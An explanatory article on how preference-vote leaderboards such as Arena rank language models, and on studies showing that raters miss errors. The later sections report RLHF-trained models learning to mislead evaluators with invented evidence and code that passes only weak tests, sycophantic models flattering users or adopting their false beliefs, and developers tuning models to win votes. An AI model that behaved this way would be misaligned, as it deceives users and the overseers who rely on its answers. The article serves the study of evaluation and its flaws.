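# Measuring whether language model answers are correct, not only whether raters like them

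## What does a preference vote measure?

Developers, buyers and researchers have two broad ways to find out which language model answers best. They can test the models on questions whose answers were fixed in advance, or they can show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. That choice is called a preference vote. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of language models, is based on millions of these votes.

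A preference vote records which answer someone liked better. People often prefer an answer because it is right, but they can also prefer a wrong one because it reads well, and the vote looks the same in both cases. The correctness of a ranking built on votes therefore depends on how often voters catch mistakes, and on what sways them when they miss one.

### One round of voting

Academics at UC Berkeley and partner universities, working as LMSYS, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The project later changed its name to LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

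In each round, the user types any question they like, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the user votes for the better reply. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site shows the models' names only after the vote, then draws new models for the next prompt. Hiding the names matters because a voter who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may vote for the company. According to its *FAQ*, Arena therefore excludes from its official rankings any vote that a user casts after learning the names.

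*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asked users only to compare two answers, because thousands of strangers would not apply the same marking scheme. A 7 out of 10 from one user means little next to a 7 from another, but anybody can say which answer they prefer. Users who could not decide could keep chatting with the same two models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The platform recorded the conversation and the choice but not the reason for it, so a single vote does not show whether the winner was more accurate, better organised or just friendlier.

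The platform had about 130,000 votes in December 2023. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, claimed more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) gave a much lower count, a little over 10 million side-by-side evaluations. On either count, the ranking is influential in the industry. When Demis Hassabis of Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he advertised its first place on the leaderboard, ZDNet Korea reports.

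### Why the founders turned to votes

Most public tests of language models in 2023 were fixed sets of questions with known answers, many of them multiple choice. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) called such tests useful but questioned whether they captured the open-ended way people talk to a chatbot. Chiang and colleagues argued that a fixed test becomes less reliable over time because its questions leak into the text used to train later models, which can then score well by having seen the answers. They also argued that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer, or one that is hard to establish.

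Panels of experts would have been an obvious alternative. The co-founder Ion Stoica did ask experts to help, but nearly all of them declined for lack of time, according to ZDNet Korea's summary of a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester. His colleague Anastasios Angelopoulos also defended the crowd on principle, arguing that a person doesn't need a doctorate to have an opinion worth counting. That argument is easier to accept for a question about the tone of a cover letter than for one about drug doses.

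### From votes to ratings

A heap of votes is not yet a ranking. No voter compares hundreds of models, and a model that has mostly met weak opponents will win more often than an equally good one that has met strong opponents. Arena deals with this through the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for exactly this kind of paired comparison. It gives every language model one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

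P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The odds that a model of strength a beats one of strength b are exp(a − b), so two models of equal strength each win half the time, and adding differences in strength multiplies the odds. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C in 60%. The predicted odds that A beats C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69% of the time, even if no voter has compared A with C. A computer estimates the strengths by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena's founders counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

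LMSYS first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An Elo rating changes after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. LMSYS reasoned that a given version of a language model mostly stays the same, so votes from any month can count equally. It switched to Bradley–Terry in late 2023, which produced steadier ratings. This assumption can fail because a company can change the model behind its public service without notice.

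Published ratings look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a change that it calls purely cosmetic. The scale uses powers of 10, as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*, the launch announcement, specified for the original ratings. To turn a gap between two published ratings into a win rate, one therefore computes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In its ranking for software and IT questions of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,549 points and GPT-6 Astra fifteenth with 1,527. The gap is 22 points, and the formula gives 0.53. So the model in first place should beat the model in fifteenth place in about 53 votes out of 100, close to a coin toss. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a far cheaper model with 1,352 points, the leader's expected win rate is 76%. (These are approximations, partly because Arena also applies style control, a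 correction for the length and formatting of answers.)

The formula contains no term for whether an answer was true. Accuracy can raise a model's rating only by winning it votes.

### Correctness, factuality and appeal

An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, or with a solution that somebody can check without asking whether anyone likes the answer. Factuality is the part of correctness that concerns checkable statements about the world, such as dates, quantities and who did what. A program that crashes is incorrect even if it contains no false statements about the world.

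Rater appeal is everything that makes a rater favour an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. It includes clear structure, a confident tone, a conclusion the rater already believed, and the appearance of being correct. Being correct can therefore add to an answer's appeal, but only if raters can tell that the answer is right, or at least that its rival is wrong.

Arena's founders set out to measure human satisfaction, which Chiang and colleagues called "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on their conference poster. The poster includes a sample vote in which one answer misreads the question, the other is correct and well organised, and the user picks the correct one. This is how voting should work, but it depends on the user noticing the misreading. In July 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference.

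Developers also use preference votes to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the votes to train a second model that predicts which answer a person will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on that prediction. As a result, an answer with errors that raters overlook can score as highly as a correct one.

### What happens when voters miss the error

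A preference vote can miss whether an answer is correct. Suppose a user pastes a rental contract into the chat and asks how much notice a tenant must give. One model reads the contract properly and answers sixty days. The other wrongly answers thirty, but in a warm tone and with a tidy list of next steps.

Let d be the probability that a voter notices the error, for instance by going back to the contract. A voter who notices it votes for the right answer. A voter who does not notice chooses on other grounds, and picks the wrong answer with probability q. The right answer can win in two ways: the voter notices, with probability d, or the voter fails to notice and happens to prefer the right answer anyway, with probability (1 − d)(1 − q). Together,

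P(right answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

If three in ten voters notice the error, and seven in ten of the others prefer the wrong answer because it is friendlier, then d = 0.3 and q = 0.7. The correct answer's share of the vote is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the vote is almost even although only one answer is correct. On Arena's scale, a 51% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 7 points.

Adding more voters would not solve this problem, as the ranges below show. Each range would contain the observed win rate of the right answer 95% of the time if all voters behaved as described and voted independently.

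| Number of votes | Likely range of the observed win rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 48% to 54% |
| 10,000 | 50% to 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.9% to 51.1% |

More votes narrow the margin of error around 51% without making the preference any stronger. A million votes would establish beyond reasonable doubt that voters slightly prefer the right answer. Arena's confidence intervals have the same limitation. They estimate how far a rating might move with a different sample of the same kind of voters, but they don't account for what those voters, as a group, tend to overlook.

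The right answer's expected share of the vote depends only on d and q. If six voters in ten noticed the error, the right answer would get 72% of the votes. If d stayed at 0.3 but the wrong answer were slightly more appealing, with q = 0.8, the right answer would get only 44%, and adding voters would make the wrong answer more likely to win overall.

The effect is even smaller in a real ranking, because two models rarely differ on every question. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on one prompt in ten, and voters split evenly on the other nine. If voters noticed every error, A would win 55% of all votes and lead by about 35 rating points. With d = 0.3 and q = 0.7, A wins 50.1% and leads by less than one point, which a reader of the leaderboard would consider a tie.

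The values of d and q here are made up, and real ones surely vary with the question and the voter. But early evidence suggests that d is below 1 on Arena. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models of the time, and had graduate students judge them again without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students had to check facts with a search engine, and needed three to five minutes for each pair. Against Llama-2-13B, the weaker of the two opponents, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the original users' votes, and 89% and 87% of the votes of two students. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement between users and students to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This was a small check on models that are now long out of date, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that people who looked things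 up gave the stronger model a bigger lead.

### What votes capture that a test of correctness leaves out

The same check can also be read in the platform's favour. Users agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in only 79% to 90%. The students disagreed mostly on prompts that had no single right answer. Such prompts are common, and a test of correctness is no use for them. One of the example prompts that LMSYS published in 2023 is a request for a short scene in which a wicked lamia coils around an unlucky, wisecracking adventurer. The person who requested that scene is a good judge of whether the response provides it.

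Even when a question has a right answer, users need more than correctness. In the rental contract example, suppose both models correctly answer sixty days. One gives the number in its first sentence and cites the clause, while the other gives it in the fourth paragraph of a long explanation of tenancy law. An examiner who checks only the number would have to give both full marks, but a tenant would readily choose the first, and that vote reflects a real difference in usefulness.

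Arena also lets users choose the questions, which on a fixed test are chosen by whoever writes it. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found about 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. LMArena estimated that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard for a developer to prepare a model for the exact questions. Voters are unpaid, so they have little reason to click at random to fill a quota, but they have just as little reason to spend five minutes checking answers with a search engine before they vote.

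It is less certain how well these prompts represent chatbot use in general. The founders expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and warned that prompts typed into a public chat page may differ from those used in specialised work. A hospital or law firm that picks a model by its Arena rating is relying on questions from people who mostly don't work in medicine or law, and on those people's ability to spot a wrong answer.

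## How often do people prefer or accept a wrong answer?

The rental contract example assumed that three voters in ten notice a mistake. Researchers have tried to measure the real share by showing people answers from language models, recording their opinions of the answers, and comparing those opinions with a separate check of the facts.

People accept a wrong answer when they believe it is correct, and prefer one when they choose it over a better answer. They can do one without the other. For example, a programmer may notice a bug in an answer and still choose it because the rest is useful.

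### How many errors people miss when they look for them

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers to look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. The crowdworkers checked each answer for seven kinds of fault, including factual errors, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth. When the models had written without special instructions, the crowdworkers flagged factual errors in 4.3% of answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

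If the authors were right, the crowd missed roughly four errors in five. Individual crowdworkers may have done better, because four people rated each answer and the majority decided, so three who saw no mistake could outvote one who found it. They earned 60p for each pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two answers for seven faults. The graduate students who re-judged Arena battles with a search engine needed three to five minutes per pair.

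Programmers did better with questions about code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They labelled ChatGPT's replies sentence by sentence, compared them with the accepted human answers, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. In a separate test, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time.

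The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the 52% is now only of historical interest. The 39% could have risen or fallen since, because newer models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The researchers also found it hard to agree on what counted as a fault. When two of them independently labelled 20 answers for correctness and other qualities, their agreement was only 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They had to revise their definitions before continuing.

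Students who could solve a problem themselves were good at judging whether an answer to it was correct. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test. They asked the students to judge answers from a set of 40 answers to competition maths problems, half of them wrong. When the students saw only the problem and the final answer, they judged correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Few people could judge an answer about drug interactions or foreign tax law as well from the question and final answer alone.

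### What makes an error harder to notice

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told the models to write either assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. The crowdworkers saw the answers but not these instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Answers in which the authors found one |
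|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns run in opposite directions. Assertive answers had the most errors according to the authors and the fewest according to the crowd. In cautious answers, the crowd flagged more than half as many errors as the authors found, but in assertive ones only about one for every eleven. (These figures leave out answers in which the model refused to respond.)

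The authors' figures are rough because they come from 300 answers in five writing styles, or about 60 per style. The difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but chance can't explain why they found so many more errors than the crowd did in ordinary and assertive answers. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

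Complicated language didn't have the same effect. The crowd flagged errors about as often in answers written in simple words (5.1%) as in answers full of technical terms (4.4%). The authors found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the technical ones, so if anything the technical answers deserved a little more trust.

Confident answers also got higher marks overall. Some raters scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, and others scored its assertiveness. The correlation between the two scores was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the higher marks, since a good answer may sound more confident. Longer answers also scored better, until they became repetitive.

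In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) examined four services, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, that answer queries in prose and link to web pages where readers can check the answers. They put 1,450 queries to each service. Thirty-four annotators then rated how helpful and informative each answer was, and judged whether the cited pages supported it. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer claimed that the James Webb telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, but the NASA page it cited reported only that Webb had confirmed its own first such planet.

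Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. A correlation that strong is more plausible between the four services' averages than across thousands of separate ratings, and in that case it rests on only four points. Liu and colleagues suspect that some services copied closely from the pages they cited. Copying makes a citation accurate, but it also adds material that has little to do with the query. The annotators may therefore have disliked clumsy, copied text rather than preferred inaccurate citations.

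A sentence can also be false even if its citation supports it, because the cited page may be wrong, and a sentence without a good citation can still be true. Liu and colleagues found that an answer can seem helpful even when its citations don't support it, but they didn't test whether readers believed anything false as a result.

### Do explanations help?

A model's explanation might help a reader find the step where the reasoning fails, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. Zhu and colleagues tested this by showing their students some answers with the model's explanation and others without. The students judged 80.9% of answers correctly with explanations and 83.6% without. Each of the 19 students judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152. That is too small to conclude that the explanations did harm, but they didn't visibly help these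 students.

Zhu and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Steyvers and others as evidence that explanations can raise people's confidence in wrong answers even when the explanations add no useful information.

To test explanations on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues replaced the students with model graders, which are language models that judge other models' answers. A simple accuracy score would have misled them. If a model gets 90% of questions right, a grader that accepts everything will score 90% without catching a single error. They therefore sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a grader had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the average of the graders' accuracy in the four groups once they had the explanation:

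verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy on wrong answers previously accepted + accuracy on wrong answers previously rejected + accuracy on right answers previously accepted + accuracy on right answers previously rejected)

Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, and the drop was concentrated on their wrong answers. Their explanations apparently do less to reveal their mistakes.

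Training one small model on preferences made graders less likely to correct their mistakes. Before the training, explanations led graders to correct 72% of the cases where they had accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem. After the training, they corrected only 60%. Wen and others have looked for a similar effect of RLHF on human raters.

Zhu and colleagues could not raise the scores by rewriting the explanations in a different style or by having the model express its confidence more accurately in words. Scores did rise when they added new information. For maths, they compared the explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which exposed inconsistencies. For factual questions, they included the results of an outside fact-check. The graders agreed only moderately with the students (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance), so people may respond differently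 from the graders.

### How often the wrong answer wins

Missing an error affects a ranking only if it changes the vote. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they chose. Most were model answers, and the rest were reference texts. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of fault. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting the text that the user had supplied lowered it much less.

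The estimate depends on the crowd's own error flags, and the later experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors. Many texts counted as error-free must therefore have contained some, which makes errors appear to lower ratings less than they do. People also could hardly have taken points off for errors they didn't notice, so the estimate is weak evidence that they care little about facts.

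The crowdworkers' overall opinion of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. To check that they were paying attention, the researchers included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true. The crowdworkers still marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge each fault separately.

The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' test preferred human answers overall, but they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. Some of ChatGPT's answers were correct, so 35% is not the rate at which they preferred wrong ones. When they preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer, they said it was because the answer was comprehensive and well written.

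A more recent paper, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), looked at ordinary conversations in PRISM, a collection of survey answers and chats with language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When asked how an AI should behave, 49% of participants called for truthfulness, more than for any other quality. The researchers also drew 50 conversations at random and checked the factual claims, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

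With only 12 responses, the true share with errors could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. The two bad choices are even harder to interpret, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many times users had a more accurate option to choose. Their examples are more informative than their percentages. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title with a real author's name on it. Some were false statistics that even reputable reference works repeat, so a user could look them up and still get them wrong.

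How users judged answers depended largely on what they knew and believed. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until they caught it making things up. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, got factually correct replies, and dismissed them as propaganda. The rental contract calculation left out voters like the second user, who reject a correct answer because it contradicts their beliefs.

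The most dramatic figure comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI answers and so gains if customers lose faith in free public votes. It reports on its website that it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer wrongly described a round 9-inch cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has an area of 117.

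Two bad votes don't establish a rate, however. Surge AI doesn't publish the 500 votes or explain how it selected them, who reviewed them, what criteria the reviewers used, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. It also headed the result "52% Wrong", although a disagreement about which of two poems or cover letters is better isn't an error.

Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate also depends on how it treated ties. If every vote had to name a winner, a reviewer would disagree with random votes half the time, so a 52% rate would mean Arena's users did no better than a coin toss. That is hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found between users and graduate students. But if Surge AI counted a disagreement whenever its reviewer named a winner and the user had pressed "tie", the rate could reach 52% without most of the votes being bad.

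### Evidence that correct answers do win votes

The best evidence in the voters' favour comes from *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 10,000 English conversations from Arena. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the two answers in each conversation on 40 traits, such as which was longer, friendlier or more factually correct. The paper then tested which traits correlated with winning.

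The measure, called strength, is roughly the share of all pairs in which the answer with more of a trait won, minus the share in which it lost. A score of zero means no association. Structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and a confident tone 0.10. Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05, so the answer that admitted more uncertainty lost slightly more often than it won.

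Formatting and length therefore had a stronger association with winning than correctness did, which fits Arena's decision to adjust its ratings for both. Voters don't necessarily care more about them, though, because the measure covers all pairs, including those in which the two answers don't differ on the trait. In a hypothetical case where 85% of pairs differ in formatting but only 30% in correctness, a strength of 0.17 would mean that the better-formatted answer wins 60% of the time when formatting differs, while 0.11 would mean that the more correct answer wins 68% of the time when correctness differs. Correctness would then have the stronger influence in the pairs where it differs.

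The label "more factually correct" is the weak point, because Gemini assigned it without a systematic fact-check. Findeis and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of two of the authors on 101 pairs. Where both sides saw a difference in correctness, Gemini picked the same answer as the authors only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for length. Random mistakes would make the link between correctness and winning look weaker than it is. But Gemini also tended to label longer, better-formatted and more confident answers as more correct, and Findeis and colleagues warn that its biases may exaggerate this pattern. If Gemini and the voters favor the same features regardless of correctness, part of the 0.11 reflects what appeals to raters.

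Expertise seems to weaken the preference for long answers a little. In another dataset, MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of answers, and the strength of this preference was about 0.31 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts.

### Why there is no single error rate

It is tempting to average these results into one figure for how often people get it wrong. But the percentages describe different things.

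| Result | What the figure counts | Who judged | Standard of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% against 20.3% (Hosking and colleagues) | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd and to the authors | Crowdworkers | The authors' own check |
| 39% (Kabir and colleagues) | Cases in which people overlooked incorrect information | 12 programmers | The researchers' labels |
| 83.6% (Zhu and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on right and wrong answers together | 19 students | The known solution |
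| 74.5% (Liu and colleagues) | Citations that support their sentence | 34 annotators | The cited page |
| 2 cases (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) | Users who picked the option with the most mistakes | PRISM participants | Sources found within 30 minutes |
| 52% (Surge AI) | Votes that the company disagreed with | Arena users | Not disclosed |

The people also had different tasks. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look for errors, and the maths students only had to decide whether an answer was right. Arena voters have no such instructions and may mainly consider which answer is more pleasant to read. People probably miss at least as many errors when nobody asks them to look, but none of these studies measured how many more.

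Even with identical tasks, the results would depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong answers (a false positive rate of 40%) and 90% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, out of 1,000 answers they accept 200 wrong ones and 450 right ones, so 31% of what they accept is wrong. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, they accept 20 wrong ones and 855 right ones, and the share falls to 2%. The readers catch the same share of errors in both cases, but they would look far more reliable in the second to someone who checked only the answers they accepted.

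## Does optimising for approval make models less accurate?

Raters overlook many errors, so a developer who optimises for their approval could end up with a model that people like better but that is no more accurate, or even less accurate. Developers can optimise for approval by training a model on people's votes and ratings, by testing several versions and releasing the one that wins the most votes, or by giving the model a more pleasing manner.

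### Training on votes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training small language models with RLHF makes their mistakes harder for people to spot.

They used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The answers that counted as correct came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

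Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, which score answers during RLHF, for the reading questions. They trained a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one on human judgements of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

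They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which of the two answers was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. On 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after the training without being told which outputs came from which stage.

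| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward learned from Arena votes, wrong answers could even account for the entire rise in approval. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, accepting another 23.5% of those would add almost 12 points to overall approval, more than the 9.4 points it gained. (This is only approximate, because the false positive rates cover just the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

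The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before the training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After it, the model's arguments were consistent and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the official ones. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

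Both models dated from 2023 and had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they were far weaker than current ones. The time limits also made the reading task very hard. Even before the training, the evaluators were wrong in more than 40% of cases, while random guessing between two answers would be wrong in 50%. People who had hours to study a passage would probably be harder to fool.

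As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The problem therefore came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the training code, which cut off each passage after roughly 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The passages average about 5,000 tokens. Llama 2, the model used for this task, could take in at most 4,096, so some shortening was necessary, but not nearly this much. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86% to 88% of cases it found too little information to answer the questions. The reward models were not given the passages, so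 they could not be used to identify correct answers. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer either, it could learn little from the training except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with a reward learned from general preferences, but gave both the model and the reward the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the text.

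Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues did not test this.

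Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out by design, because real raters don't have time to check a long text either. That is true of many raters, but the published paper doesn't mention the missing text, and a user who pastes a rental contract into a chat normally gives the model all of it. The original experiment is closer to a case where the model cannot answer the question and the rater cannot check the answer. The two experiments suggest that training on preferences can improve accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong answers. When neither is possible, the training may mostly teach the model to be persuasive.

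### Do voters reward agreement?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed helpfulness votes published by the AI company Anthropic to find out whether preference votes encourage it. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the winner. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But truthful answers were also more likely to win, other things being equal, and the preference for truth conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is mistaken.

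*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined that distinction in votes from Arena, the Anthropic data and a third collection, Community Alignment. A model grader compared how much each answer validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found may therefore be a preference for answers that correctly agree with the user.

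In experiments on personal advice, people preferred a model that took their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, recruited 1,604 people. Half read about a dispute in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the other half chatted with a model about a real conflict of their own. In both groups, some participants got a sycophantic model and the rest got one that didn't automatically endorse their behaviour.

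Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Questions such as whether to apologise to a friend have no reference answer, so the experiments don't measure factual errors. But the experiments show why votes from the people receiving the advice can favour a model that tells them what they want to hear.

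### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

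OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval despite the experts' misgivings and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

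OpenAI's account is useful because companies rarely explain in such detail how a bad release happened. But OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no figures for factual accuracy. The thumbs-up data probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, or how many more false answers users received.

### How current models treat a mistaken user

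Models still give in to mistaken users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which users stated a wrong belief and models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Agreement rates can overstate the user's influence, however, because a model might have given the same wrong answer if the user had not stated it.

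Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches, with the models' reasoning modes on and off. They asked each question with and without the user's opinion. Adding a user's wrong belief lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and reasoning mode, by at most 5.2 percentage points. Doubao was almost unaffected with its reasoning mode on.

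Individual answers changed more than overall accuracy did. With reasoning off, DeepSeek switched 12.1% of its previously correct answers to the user's wrong one and 18.4% to "uncertain". Since overall accuracy never fell by more than 5.2 points, other answers presumably became correct. Some of these changes may also be ordinary variation between attempts. Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to adopt the user's false belief when they had been uncertain at first. Qwen did this in 56.1% of such cases.

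Telling the models to judge the facts independently raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but did not raise it for DeepSeek or Doubao, which sometimes replaced correct answers with "uncertain". A developer who counted only how often models agreed with false beliefs could mistake these abstentions for better accuracy. The tests also cannot show where the sycophancy came from, because they compare finished models rather than versions trained with and without preference votes.

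### Choosing which version to release

Developers can also optimise for votes without training on them. They often have several versions of a new model that differ in their final training. If they enter all of them in Arena and release the one voters prefer, the voters have chosen how the released model behaves.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find it that good. They were using a slightly different version from the ranked one, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog (2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the publicly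 available version to the site and tightened its rules. The episode shows that a developer can tune a model for Arena's voters, but it doesn't show whether the tuned version made more factual errors.

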